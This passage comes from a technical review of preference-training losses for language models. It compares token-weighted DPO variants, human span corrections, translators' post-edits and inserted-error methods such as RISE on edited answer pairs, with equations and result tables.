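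The random control doesn't isolate the effect of token choice, because its weights spread over the full range from 0 to 1, while the real weights stay between 0.27 and 0.73. A better control would shuffle each answer's real weights among its tokens, which keeps their distribution and changes only which token gets which weight. *GAW-PO* doesn't include such a control, and it includes neither control at $\beta=0.1$, the setting used in the main comparison.

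### How one-sided weights change the shared text

The constant weight works so well because it is an anchor in disguise. With the same weight $w$ on every rejected token, the direction of the update is

$$g^+-w\,g^-=w\,(g^+-g^-)+(1-w)\,g^+$$

The first term is DPO's update, and the second trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. At $w=0.489$, their coefficients are almost equal. Bounded-DPO with $m=0.5$ begins training with the same mixture, since its rejected gradient has a coefficient of 0.5 at the first step. Unlike the usual likelihood term, the imitation term here is multiplied by DPO's scaling factor, so it shrinks as the weighted margin grows.

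For a minimally edited pair, weights on the rejected side alone stop the prefix from cancelling. A prefix token contributes its full gradient on the chosen side and $w_t$ times the same gradient on the rejected side. What remains is

$$(1-w_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Since $w_t$ is at most 0.73, at least 27% of the gradient remains, and it always points toward a higher probability. The share will usually be larger because the chosen direction in step 2 includes the prefix token's own gradient, which makes a positive score, and so a weight below 0.5, more likely.

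This answers the objection of Fodeh and colleagues that an edited pair does nothing for a correct prefix token to which the model gives a low probability. But it also lets the model reduce the loss without learning the edit. Suppose the shared prefix has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5. Raising all their probabilities to nearly 1 would add about 22 nats to the weighted margin, more than the 20 in the earlier example. Giving the matching chosen tokens the same weights would make the shared terms cancel again, but it would also remove the anchor.

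The smaller penalty helps in the suffix. The shared token in the three-token example lost 0.045 under DPO. It loses 0.014 with a weight of 0.489 on the rejected side, and only 0.001 with a weight of 0.27. The method would reduce the damage after the edit but not reverse it, at least when the wrong context lowers the token's predictability as much as it does in this example.

### Which losses have trained on edited pairs

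Few of these calculations have a matching experiment. The experiments for GAW-PO, Se-DPO and Bounded-DPO used ordinary training pairs, whose answers share a short prefix at most. So did those for TIS-DPO, apart from a test on pairs that a model wrote under opposite instructions. DPO-Positive was developed to address a problem with close pairs, but Cho and colleagues compared it with the other anchors on ordinary pairs.

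D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used their anchored losses to train on revised answers, though the revisions were heavy. Jiang and colleagues tested token weights on rewritten pairs and gained more from editing the pairs than from weighting the tokens. Lai and colleagues also tested token weights on rewritten pairs, and in *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues put extra weight on the segments that people had corrected.

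Yakovleva and colleagues have by far the smallest edits, and their results are the strongest evidence for a localized loss, but they trained without rejected answers. Their untested DPO version ends each pair at the edited span, so it needs no mask or weights. Comparing it with DPO on the full responses would show how much of the problem comes from the suffix, which would help settle whether the loss must pick out the tokens.

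## Whether human corrections of a span beat rankings and full rewrites

Yakovleva and colleagues could use scripts and GPT-5 for the editing because a rule such as "avoid commas" is easy to check. Many faults are harder to find, such as a wrong detail in a photo description or an awkward phrase in a translation, and developers often pay people to look for them. After reading an answer closely, an annotator can rank it against another, correct the faulty span, or mark the span for a model to rewrite. In two studies that compared them, training on corrections worked better than training on rankings. There is little evidence, though, that correcting one span at a time works better than rewriting the whole answer.

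### Correcting image descriptions by hand

In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues argue for corrections because a corrected answer differs from the original in few irrelevant ways, which is much the same reason D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give. Corrections also spare annotators from having to choose between answers with different errors. If one description misreads a clock and another miscounts the people, neither is clearly better, and ranking them doesn't indicate the correct time.

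The 1,400 corrected answers came from a model called Muffin. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 16.5% numbers. To train Muffin on the results, Yu and colleagues used DPO but replaced each answer's log-probability with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in U}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],\qquad N=|U|+\gamma|C|$$

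$U$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $C$ is the set of tokens in the corrected segments, and $\gamma$ is 5. If 5 of an answer's 60 tokens are in $C$, they get 31% of the weight, compared with 8% if all tokens were weighted equally.

Dividing by $N$ gives each token in the shared prefix a weight of $1/N$, and $N$ differs between the two answers if the correction and the error differ in length. The prefix terms then no longer cancel. For example, if 2 tokens replace the 5 wrong ones, $N$ is 80 for the rejected answer and 65 for the chosen one, so training directly pushes up the probability of the prefix. If the correction is longer than the error, training pushes that probability down.

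People then checked the trained model's answers to 146 prompts. The share with at least one error had fallen from 74.7% to 55.5%. Half of this drop came from a separate stage of training on a public question-answering dataset, which by itself brought the rate to 65.1%. But that stage did not reduce errors about objects, which appeared in 33.6% of Muffin's answers originally, 34.3% after the question-answering stage alone, and 21.9% after training on the corrections as well.

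To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues replaced their corrections with 2,200 rankings of whole answers from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. As few as 200 corrections gave about the same error rate as all the rankings. The format of the feedback may not fully explain this elevenfold difference in the number of examples, because the corrections fix Muffin's own mistakes, while the rankings presumably compare answers from a different model. Yu and colleagues also consider the quality of existing ranking data unsatisfactory, so more careful rankings might have done better.

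The token weights contributed much less than the data. Plain DPO on the same corrections had an error rate of 57.5%, two points higher than with the weights, a difference of 3 answers out of 146. The weights reduced answers with position errors from 17 to 11 but raised those with counting errors from 17 to 21. Differences this small could easily be noise, though Yu and colleagues take the ablation as evidence for the weights.

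They also tried fine-tuning the model on 1,200 complete descriptions by the stronger GPT-4V. It then mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects, and its error rate rose to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate. Apparently it had learned to describe more than it could see. This shows a risk of training on text far beyond a model's abilities, although it doesn't test full rewrites as preference pairs, because the model was trained by imitation. A correction carries less of that risk because it keeps most of the model's own text.

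### Marking errors without correcting them

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, collected marks but no corrections. Their dataset, M-HalDetect, contains 16,000 image descriptions by a model called InstructBLIP. Annotators labelled spans as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning subjective comment on the scene. Without corrections there are no pairs, so the loss handles each span $s$ separately:

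$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\pm\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)}\Big)$$

The sign is positive for an accurate span and negative for an inaccurate one, and $x$ includes all the text before the span. In a human evaluation on 50 images, the share of descriptive text that was inaccurate fell from 29% to 17%.

This loss lowers the probability of an inaccurate span without determining what replaces it. That became a problem when Gunjal and colleagues also penalized the analysis spans. Inaccurate text then made up 30% of the descriptions, no better than before training, and 42% when the model sampled its words more randomly. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a general remark about the scene, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that penalizing this remark made the model continue after it had no more accurate details to add. Even the better version of the training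 seemed to make descriptions slightly more generic.

More recent work has returned to labels without corrections. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class pairs based on expert corrections as an early approach and prefer to train on whatever the model currently writes. They compiled a table showing which of 160 kinds of object appear in each of 5,000 images. During training, a program looks up every object the model mentions, and each clause gets its own reward or penalty. On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, they report a score that combines accuracy with coverage of the objects present. Their method raised the score from 76.5 to 82.8. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that gives each answer a single reward, lowered it to 69.9 because the model learned to avoid errors by mentioning fewer objects. Studies that report only error rates can therefore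 be misleading. Long and colleagues did not include human corrections in the comparison, however, and a lookup table can't check tone or clarity.

### Letting a model mark and rewrite

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, did without human annotators altogether. GPT-4 and GPT-4V marked faulty sentences in a small set of image descriptions and rated each fault from 1 (minor) to 3 (major). The researchers trained a detection model on these marks. For each new description, the detector flagged the faults and LLaVA-1.5-13B rewrote the text to remove them. The method, HSA-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by $S$, the average severity over its sentences, where a faultless sentence counts as 0:

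$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[R^+-S\,R^-]\big)$$

This is meant to penalize serious errors more heavily. But a weight below 1 on the rejected side also acts as an anchor, as in GAW-PO. A single major error in five sentences gives an $S$ of only 0.6. $S$ exceeds 1 only if errors are both frequent and serious, for example if more than a third of the sentences contain a major error.

For each kind of training, the table gives the percentage of answers that mention an object that isn't in the image, measured on the Object HalBench benchmark. It also gives the percentage of objects in the image that the model mentions, measured on a different benchmark, AMBER.

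| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Answers with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 51.0 |
| Rewrites without marks | 42.1 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4V's feedback on whole answers | 17.0 | 53.6 |
| Rewrites with marks, plain DPO | 6.7 | 47.8 |
| Rewrites with marks, severity weights | 5.3 | 47.3 |

Adding the marks took the same rewriting model from nearly useless to very effective, so they must contain most of the useful information. The severity weights add little, like the token weights in *RLHF-V*. Some of the improvement probably comes from saying less, since coverage fell by three to four points, whereas feedback on whole answers raised coverage.

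Xiao and colleagues estimated that 16,000 pairs cost $600, compared with $4,800 for human annotation. Each human correction may still be more effective. Their model needed roughly 8,000 pairs to get below GPT-4V's 13.6% on Object HalBench, while Yu and colleagues reached 12.2% with 1,400 human corrections. However, the two projects started from different models, and Yu and colleagues had the additional question-answering stage.

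### Improvement chains

People seem to write better replacements than models, at least in creative writing. *LAMP*, the corpus behind *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), contains over 8,000 small edits that professional writers made to text from language models. When writers compared the versions, they preferred text edited by other writers to text edited by a model, and ranked unedited text last. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trains reward models on 1,282 pairs of drafts and edited versions from this corpus, and these models judged writing quality better than GPT-4o did. But editing by hand is demanding, as CH-Wang and colleagues point out, and hard to scale up. In their method, people only mark faults and give reasons, and the model writes the replacements.

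The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the task was to answer difficult questions about a document, such as a restaurant review, a news article or a research paper. Four annotators each saw two answers to a question. They highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list (including 19 for dislikes, such as "It's too wordy"), and ranked the two answers. An average answer had 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked ones. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for ranking alone, presumably because annotators spend most of the time reading. Each annotated pair of answers yields one preference pair from the ranking and, on average, 9.4 more from the rewrites.

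Each answer's successive rewrites form a chain, and the 1,303 steps in the 277 chains are larger than minimal edits. The annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in 1,448 spans, or roughly 80 words per span, so a typical step probably replaces several sentences.

CH-Wang and colleagues compared four ways of making preference pairs. "Rankings" pairs two independent answers. "First edits" pairs the original answer with the version in which the model has fixed only the first disliked span. "Full rewrites" pairs the original with the last version in the chain of edits, and "stepwise edits" pairs each version with the next. They rated the trained models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a lead of $d$ points corresponds to a win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$.

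| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference from top model (95% interval) | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Rankings | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, equal number | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
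| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | **1634** | – | **1629** |

Stepwise edits lead rankings by 169 points among human judges, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 73%. The interval barely excludes zero because the judges made only 263 comparisons among seven models, or about 12 per pair. The model judge made 2,898 comparisons and found a larger gap, with an interval well above zero. The advantage over rankings is therefore probably real.

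It is less clear that the corrections themselves produced the advantage. Every model trained on edited pairs was first trained to imitate the final rewrites. The ranking model skipped this stage because rankings don't come with rewrites. Imitation alone didn't improve the model (1377 against 1383), so its direct benefit was probably small, but it could still have made the later preference training more effective. The losses also differed. CH-Wang and colleagues used validation data to choose the best of four losses for each method, which was DPO for rankings and APO-down for all the edited pairs. The chosen answers in the edited pairs were probably better too. With rankings, the chosen answer is only the better of two samples, while the final rewrite in a chain is, according to CH-Wang and colleagues, often better than any answer the model would give directly.

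### Stepwise edits against full rewrites

The comparison between full rewrites and stepwise edits avoids most of these problems. Both methods use the same marks, rewriter and starting point, and differ mainly in how close the two answers in a pair are. With 277 pairs each, stepwise edits lead by 8 points among human judges, which predicts a win rate of 51%, while the model judge puts full rewrites ahead by 15 points. With nearly five times as many pairs, stepwise edits lead by 22 points. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this lead isn't statistically significant, although they claim an advantage over full rewrites in their abstract. They also note that a model could produce the full rewrite more efficiently in a single step.

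There is a mathematical reason to expect similar results, at least with DPO. Call the versions in a chain $a^0,a^1,\dots,a^k$. Every version except the first and last is the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in the next, so when the gradients add up, the middle versions cancel:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^{i+1})-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^{i})\big]=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^{k})-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^{0})$$

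At the start of training, all pairs have the same scaling factor, so a chain of stepwise pairs gives exactly the same update as one full rewrite. Later, each stepwise pair's factor shrinks as the model learns that fix, while the other pairs keep their influence. A full rewrite has only one factor, so a single easy fix can enlarge the margin enough to reduce the influence of all the others. This would favour stepwise edits in a long training run. The argument doesn't carry over exactly to the experiment, because APO-down pushes down both answers in a pair and the middle versions no longer cancel.

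Among methods with equally small edits, first edits and the random sample of stepwise edits differ the most. Both have the same number of pairs and fix one span per pair, but first edits score 95 points lower with human judges and 167 lower with the model judge. First edits always repair the earliest fault in an answer, so the pairs include few examples of faults that tend to come later. Which faults the pairs cover seems to matter more here than how small the edits are.

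When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on the stepwise pairs, training sometimes degenerated catastrophically. They don't report how often this happened or how the probabilities changed.

### Annotators who mark different spans

To measure agreement, CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators mark the same 100 items. The annotators agreed moderately on the rankings, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on exact spans and the reasons for marking them was negligible.

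This variation seems to be a problem for a method meant to locate faults. CH-Wang and colleagues reply that the annotators were not asked to mark every fault. One person may leave a span unmarked but agree, if asked, that it is a weakness, and two people may mark slightly different spans for the same complaint. The researchers therefore treat the variation as information about the range of human preferences.

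The reply is reasonable, since a pair can be useful even if another annotator would have fixed a different fault. But the study didn't test whether annotators would endorse each other's marks, though asking them would have been easy. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences of opinion, since the list of reasons includes "I just disagree with it." With four annotators and 277 chains, the trained model may partly reflect those annotators' tastes. The problem should be milder for the image descriptions in *RLHF-V*, where a correction is usually right or wrong.

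### Is a correction a preference?

The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO assumes that people compare two finished answers. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) describe post-editing as reversing this order, since the editor starts with one text and creates the second by trying to improve it. They argue that the preference for the edited text is therefore reliable by construction.

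Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, give a condition under which such data fits DPO's assumption. Let $q(y'\mid y)$ be the probability that a user edits $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal model (leaving out the prompt). The condition is

$$\frac{q(y'\mid y)}{q(y\mid y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)}$$

A pair of texts can enter the dataset in two ways. Either the model writes $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the model writes $y'$ and the user changes it to $y$. The first has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y'\mid y)$, and the second is the same with the texts exchanged. Dividing the first by the sum of both and applying the condition gives the chance that $y'$ is the edited version:

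$$P(y'\succ y)=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the ideal log-ratios as rewards.

The condition implies that users sometimes edit a better text into a worse one, unless the ideal model would never write the worse one. Such edits may be realistic for matters of style. But no competent editor changes 48 to 46 in the pens example, so the ratio is infinite and the margin should grow without limit. Berger and colleagues avoid this unlimited growth with IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin of $1/(2\beta)$ and penalizes any excess. CH-Wang and colleagues worry instead that a step in a chain may not be an improvement, because a half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose, and so worse than both the original and the final version.

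Users of writing and coding assistants produce such edits in the course of their normal work. Misra and colleagues note that a developer can train a model to imitate the edited text, use the text in preference pairs, or train the model to minimize the amount of editing. They prove that each use has different strengths, and they get the best results by training several models and letting a simple algorithm learn which one needs the least editing. So far they have tested this only with simulated users.

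### Translators' corrections

Translation agencies have been collecting human corrections for years, because translators routinely correct machine output before publication, which is called post-editing. Berger and colleagues used 7,000 post-edited German translations and 9,290 Russian ones as preference pairs for Tower, a multilingual language model, with the raw machine translation as the rejected answer. Training the model only to imitate the post-edits tended to make the faulty originals more probable too, presumably because the two texts are so similar. This is the main argument for keeping the originals as rejected answers.

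Imitation followed by IPO gave the best results. On German, the untrained model scored 94.8 out of 100 on an automatic measure of quality. Imitation alone raised this to 97.0, IPO alone to 97.2, and the two in sequence to 97.5. On Russian, where the untrained model often didn't translate the text at all, IPO alone reached only 72.9, compared with 93.6 for imitation alone and 94.4 for the two in sequence. Preference training can therefore depend heavily on what comes before it, so the missing imitation stage matters in CH-Wang and colleagues' comparison with rankings.

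In a later paper from the same group, *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) studied much smaller corrections. They selected 123,518 examples in which a translator had replaced one dictionary term with another. For example, the company's dictionary has 27 possible German translations for the English word "transfer". Training the model to imitate the post-edits raised its share of correct terms from 36.1% to 53.7%. Further training after that had smaller effects, shown here with COMET, a measure of general translation quality.

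| Further training | Correct terms (%) | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 83.14 |
| Imitation of the terms only | 56.1 | 82.74 |
| Imitation of whole text and terms | 55.8 | 83.01 |
| Imitation and preference loss on whole text | 54.6 | 82.65 |
| Imitation and preference loss on terms only | 55.9 | 82.62 |
| Imitation of whole text, preference loss on terms | 55.6 | 83.15 |
| All four losses | 56.3 | 83.03 |

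Training on the terms alone improved them but made the rest of the translation worse, and also imitating the whole text prevented most of this damage. Adding both preference losses to both kinds of imitation gained half a point. So translators' corrections are clearly useful, but most of the benefit comes from imitating them, and the contrast with the wrong term adds little. One limit may be that translators don't all choose the same term for the same meaning. Neither study compared post-edits with rankings of the same translations.

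### Corrections of an older model

A correction is most useful when it fixes a mistake that the model in training makes. Corrections lose this advantage when developers replace the model but keep the data. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where the available post-edits corrected earlier translation systems and the current model, GPT-OSS 120B, was already better in most respects. Translators had kept much of the old systems' wording. Of about 24,000 Hindi post-edits, 55% were closer to the old translation and only 24% were closer to the current model's.

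The post-edits still had something to teach. The researchers had selected them for a more conversational style and better punctuation, which the current model lacked. But the usual methods hardly improved the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks. It changed by +1.8 percentage points with imitation, −0.4 with DPO and +0.6 with APO-down. The loss that worked treats neither text in the pair as a model to copy:

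$$\mathcal{L}=\sigma(\tilde r^+)-\sigma(\tilde r^+-\tilde r^-)+\lambda\max\Big(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\Big)$$

The first two terms are those of APO-down, except that each $\tilde r$ adds to the answer's log-ratio a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the reference at every position. The last term anchors $y_b$, the current model's own translation, instead of the chosen answer. The post-edit thus sets the direction of the update, and the anchor keeps the model from getting worse overall.

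With this loss, the pass rate rose by 14.9 points when scored by a model judge, and by 13.8 when scored by professional translators, who checked 2,000 segments. APO-down with the anchor but without the position-by-position term gained 7.4 points. However, the share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points with the model judge and 3.5 with the translators, mostly because the trained model left some words untranslated. On Turkish, where the researchers didn't filter the post-edits by type, the gain was 4.6 points, but no humans checked the result.

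Rankings of an old system's output would also go out of date. But corrected answers also keep the old system's phrasing, so imitating them can make a better model worse. Dhaipule and colleagues recommend their loss only for this situation. If the corrections are better than the model's own output in every respect, they recommend imitating the corrections.

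## Whether inserted errors teach a model to avoid them

Developers can also make pairs without human corrections by inserting an error into a correct answer. This takes little effort, because almost any change to a number makes a calculation wrong and nobody has to search for an existing mistake. Developers hope that a model that learns to prefer 48 to an inserted 46 will later make fewer such mistakes. Models usually improve after this training, but in the best-known experiment most of the improvement doesn't depend on the inserted errors.

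### Damaging one step at a time

That experiment used RISE, a method for mathematics that Xu and colleagues introduced in October 2024. They had found that about 75% of Qwen2-7B-Instruct's errors were slips within an otherwise sensible step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term. RISE builds pairs around such slips:

1. The model attempts each of about 9,000 problems five times. If it gets a problem right at least once and wrong at least once, a correct and an incorrect solution form an ordinary pair.
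2. The same model damages every step of the correct solution. A randomly chosen prompt specifies the kind of edit and tells the model not to mention that the result is wrong. The edit-distance filter then discards any step that has changed too much.
3. The training data for each problem consist of the ordinary pair and a random sample of the edited steps, one for Qwen2 models and three for Llama-3.1 models.

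Nobody checks that each edit introduces an error, but Xu and colleagues argue that mathematics is so sensitive to changes that even a small model's edits will almost always introduce one.

The loss compares whole solutions in an ordinary pair but only single steps in an edited one. This leaves fewer shared tokens after the edit, which protects the correct step's probability. For example, if a solution has six steps of 40 tokens each and the edit falls in the middle of the second step, a pair of whole solutions would share about 180 tokens after the edit, while the pair of steps shares only about 20.

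As a further safeguard, the loss includes a likelihood term that applies only when the correct text has become less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[R^+<0]\,\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[R^+<0]$ is 1 when the log-ratio of the correct text is negative and 0 otherwise. For an edited pair, $y^+$ is the correct step and $x$ includes the steps before it. DPO-Positive applies its penalty under the same condition, but that penalty weakens as the margin grows, while this term adds a constant push of $\lambda=0.05$.

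That push is small at first. With $\beta$ at 0.4, as in the 7B and 8B runs, DPO's coefficient on the correct text starts at 0.2, and the likelihood term adds a quarter of that, assuming both sum over tokens. In the earlier three-token example, the likelihood term would stop the shared token from losing probability only after DPO's coefficient had fallen below about 0.017, which requires a margin of almost 8 nats.

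### What the edited pairs add

Xu and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved after training with the full method, with parts of it removed, and with only imitation of the same correct solutions.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
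|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| RISE | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| RISE without the likelihood term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |
| Imitating the correct solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 | – | – |

Qwen2-7B gained 7.7 points on MATH (7.9 in the paper's abstract). Ordinary pairs alone account for 6.0 of those points, which leaves 1.7 for the edited pairs, or about 85 of the 5,000 test problems. Training the model only to imitate correct solutions raised its score by 6.9 points, so most of the improvement on MATH doesn't require training on errors.

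Wrong answers were more useful outside mathematics. Imitation lowered Qwen2-7B's score on a set of logic puzzles from 21.5 to 12.5, and on HumanEval, a coding test, from 43.9 to 31.1. DPO on ordinary pairs kept both scores roughly the same, at 20.8 and 45.1, and RISE raised them to 23.2 and 47.5. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so RISE's lead over DPO on that test is four problems.

The result for edited pairs alone is better evidence that inserted errors can teach something. A model trained only on damaged steps, with no complete wrong solutions, did about as well as one trained on its own failures. Combining the two kinds of pairs worked best, but RISE then had at least twice as many pairs per problem as the DPO run. A run with equally many ordinary pairs would show whether the extra data explains the 1.7-point difference. More data alone doesn't seem to help much, since increasing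 the number of attempts per problem brought more problems into training but lowered accuracy.

More edited pairs didn't always help either. Qwen2-7B's accuracy on both benchmarks fell as the number of pairs per problem rose from one to all of them. Llama did best with three, which Xu and colleagues connect to its solutions being around three steps longer than Qwen2's. Loosening the edit-distance filter slightly reduced Qwen2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, from 88.5% at the strictest setting to 87.7% at the loosest. On MATH, the strictest and loosest settings tied at 59.3%, and an intermediate one gave the 59.9% in the table.

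The benefit was smaller in stronger models. Training raised MATH scores by 1.0 point for Qwen2-72B and 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B. On AIME24, a set of 30 harder competition problems, they solved 4 and 7 problems respectively, the same as before training. Xu and colleagues suggest that failures on such problems aren't careless mistakes. Step-DPO, an earlier method that also compares single steps but needs annotations from GPT-4, did better than RISE on MATH at 72B (70.8% against 69.8%) but much worse at 7B (55.8% against 59.9%). For the newer Qwen2.5-7B, RISE's advantage over DPO on MATH was 0.06 points, or three problems.

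### Which errors became rarer

Because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has learned to avoid the kinds of error it saw, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the first error in each wrong solution to the MATH problems. Substitution errors and omitted terms became rarer with RISE but not with ordinary DPO. Other errors, mainly misunderstandings of a problem or a concept, became more common with both methods, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE. Part of this increase may come from counting only the first error, since a model that avoids an early slip may misunderstand something later, and that then counts as its first error.

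This is the most direct evidence that inserted errors work as intended, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the labels. The researchers checked 50 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 46, or 92%. Based on the accuracy figures, RISE left about 2,005 wrong solutions and DPO about 2,090, a difference of 85. If 8% of the labels are wrong, about 160 are wrong for RISE alone. These errors would mostly cancel out if GPT-4o made the same mistakes about both models, but substitution and omission are such small categories that a few dozen wrong labels could change their ranking.

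### Does the kind of error matter?

The choice of inserted errors made little difference in RISE, though it should matter if models learn to avoid the particular errors they see. Qwen2-7B scored 59.9% on MATH with a random mixture of error types, and 59.0%, 58.6% and 58.7% when calculation, substitution and omission errors dominated, respectively. A single prompt to "introduce an error" of any kind gave 59.7%.

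The errors may not even have to be plausible. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024), which predates RISE, replaced every digit in a correct step with a random one. Falcon2-11B scored 54.7% on GSM8K before training, 55.4% after imitating the reference solutions and 58.9% after DPO with the corrupted steps as the rejected ones. When weaker models wrote the rejected steps instead, it scored 53.7% with steps from Gemma-2B-it and 56.1% with steps from Llama-7B. The correct steps were the same in each case, and *PORT* also corrupted the digits in the weaker models' steps, so those were usually wrong too. On GSM8K, a crude edit of the correct step therefore worked better than a separately written wrong step, which supports the case for close pairs. On ARC, a set of science questions, the steps from Llama-7B worked better than the correct steps with random digits (77.1% against 76.0%).

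A program can also target the errors that a model tends to make. In *MARD*, Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how two drugs interact. They audited its recurring mistakes, then made rejected answers by changing only the final prediction, for example by reversing which drug affects the other. The written reasoning stays identical byte for byte, so the model can't tell the answers apart by style or length. But if the prediction comes after the reasoning, all of the reasoning is a shared prefix that cancels out, so these pairs train only the conclusion. The finished model predicted interactions between unfamiliar pairs of drugs better than GPT-4o, but it also benefited from several other training methods.

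Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *SeaPO* that targeting specific types of error matters. They use a model to rewrite good answers to include faulty logic, incorrect facts or calculations, or fabrications, but don't limit the changes to a short span. Most of their experiments use KTO, a loss that trains on good and bad answers separately instead of in pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an equal mixture of the three types raised the average of seven test scores from 64.3 to 70.2, compared with 68.5 for errors of no specified type. But the two scored almost the same on MATH, at 56.5 and 56.6. On GSM8K, inserting incorrect facts and calculations lowered the score from 72.5 to 69.6, while inserting fabrications raised it to 74.4. One would expect the reverse if the model were learning to avoid the errors in its training data.

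Rao and colleagues report that the model scored 72.5% on GSM8K and 47.2% on MATH before any training, but Xu and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 91.8% and 74.4%. The gap most likely comes from different prompts or different ways of extracting the final answer. Some of the gains in *SeaPO* could therefore come from better-formatted answers instead of fewer errors.

The same caution applies to two of their other comparisons that bear on minimal edits. Rejected answers with many errors produced a better average than those with few (68.5 against 66.4), but on MATH few errors worked slightly better (57.3 against 56.6). Answers that were almost entirely wrong did worst on both measures. Rao and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the errors. The average was 70.2 when the model in training wrote them, 66.4 when a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family did, and 71.0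 when a 72-billion-parameter one did. Xu and colleagues chose self-editing because they believe a model is better at finding its own error-prone tokens, but in this comparison the larger model's errors were at least as useful.

Avoiding errors is a different skill from noticing them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained on multiplication and sudoku solutions, a fifth of which contained inserted errors. An exclamation and the right step followed each error, and the loss covered only those two parts. This training didn't teach the models to correct themselves, and changing the weight on the correction tokens didn't significantly improve the results.

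### A wrong word or a wrong sentence

The plausibility of an inserted error matters much more in image descriptions. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model corrupt its own descriptions with the kinds of errors such models usually make. They choose an object that isn't in the description but often appears with the objects that are, such as a dining table in a room with a couch. The model then writes a sentence about this object without seeing the image, and this sentence replaces one of the original sentences, with later ones more likely to be replaced. By default, the method replaces a fifth of the sentences.

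The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same images with different edits to the rejected responses. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an object not in the image.

| How the rejected description was made | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.0 |
| New sentence about a likely but absent object | 38.1 |
| New sentence about a random absent object | 44.4 |
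| Only the object word changed | 49.6 |
| New sentence with no object specified | 66.7 |

The smallest edit, changing one word, had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues suggest that the new word often clashes with its sentence, making the mistake too absurd to be informative. If "A cat walks across the couch" becomes "A lamp walks across the couch", a model can reject the sentence without looking at the picture. Arithmetic is different because the surrounding text determines the right number, so the model should learn to avoid a clash such as 46 after "4 × 12 =".

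In the last row of the table, where no object was specified, the model often failed to write anything false. Many pairs therefore had no real difference in quality, and training on them made the descriptions worse. Among valid edits, replacing 20% of the sentences led to a higher score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, than replacing 60% in a single round of training.

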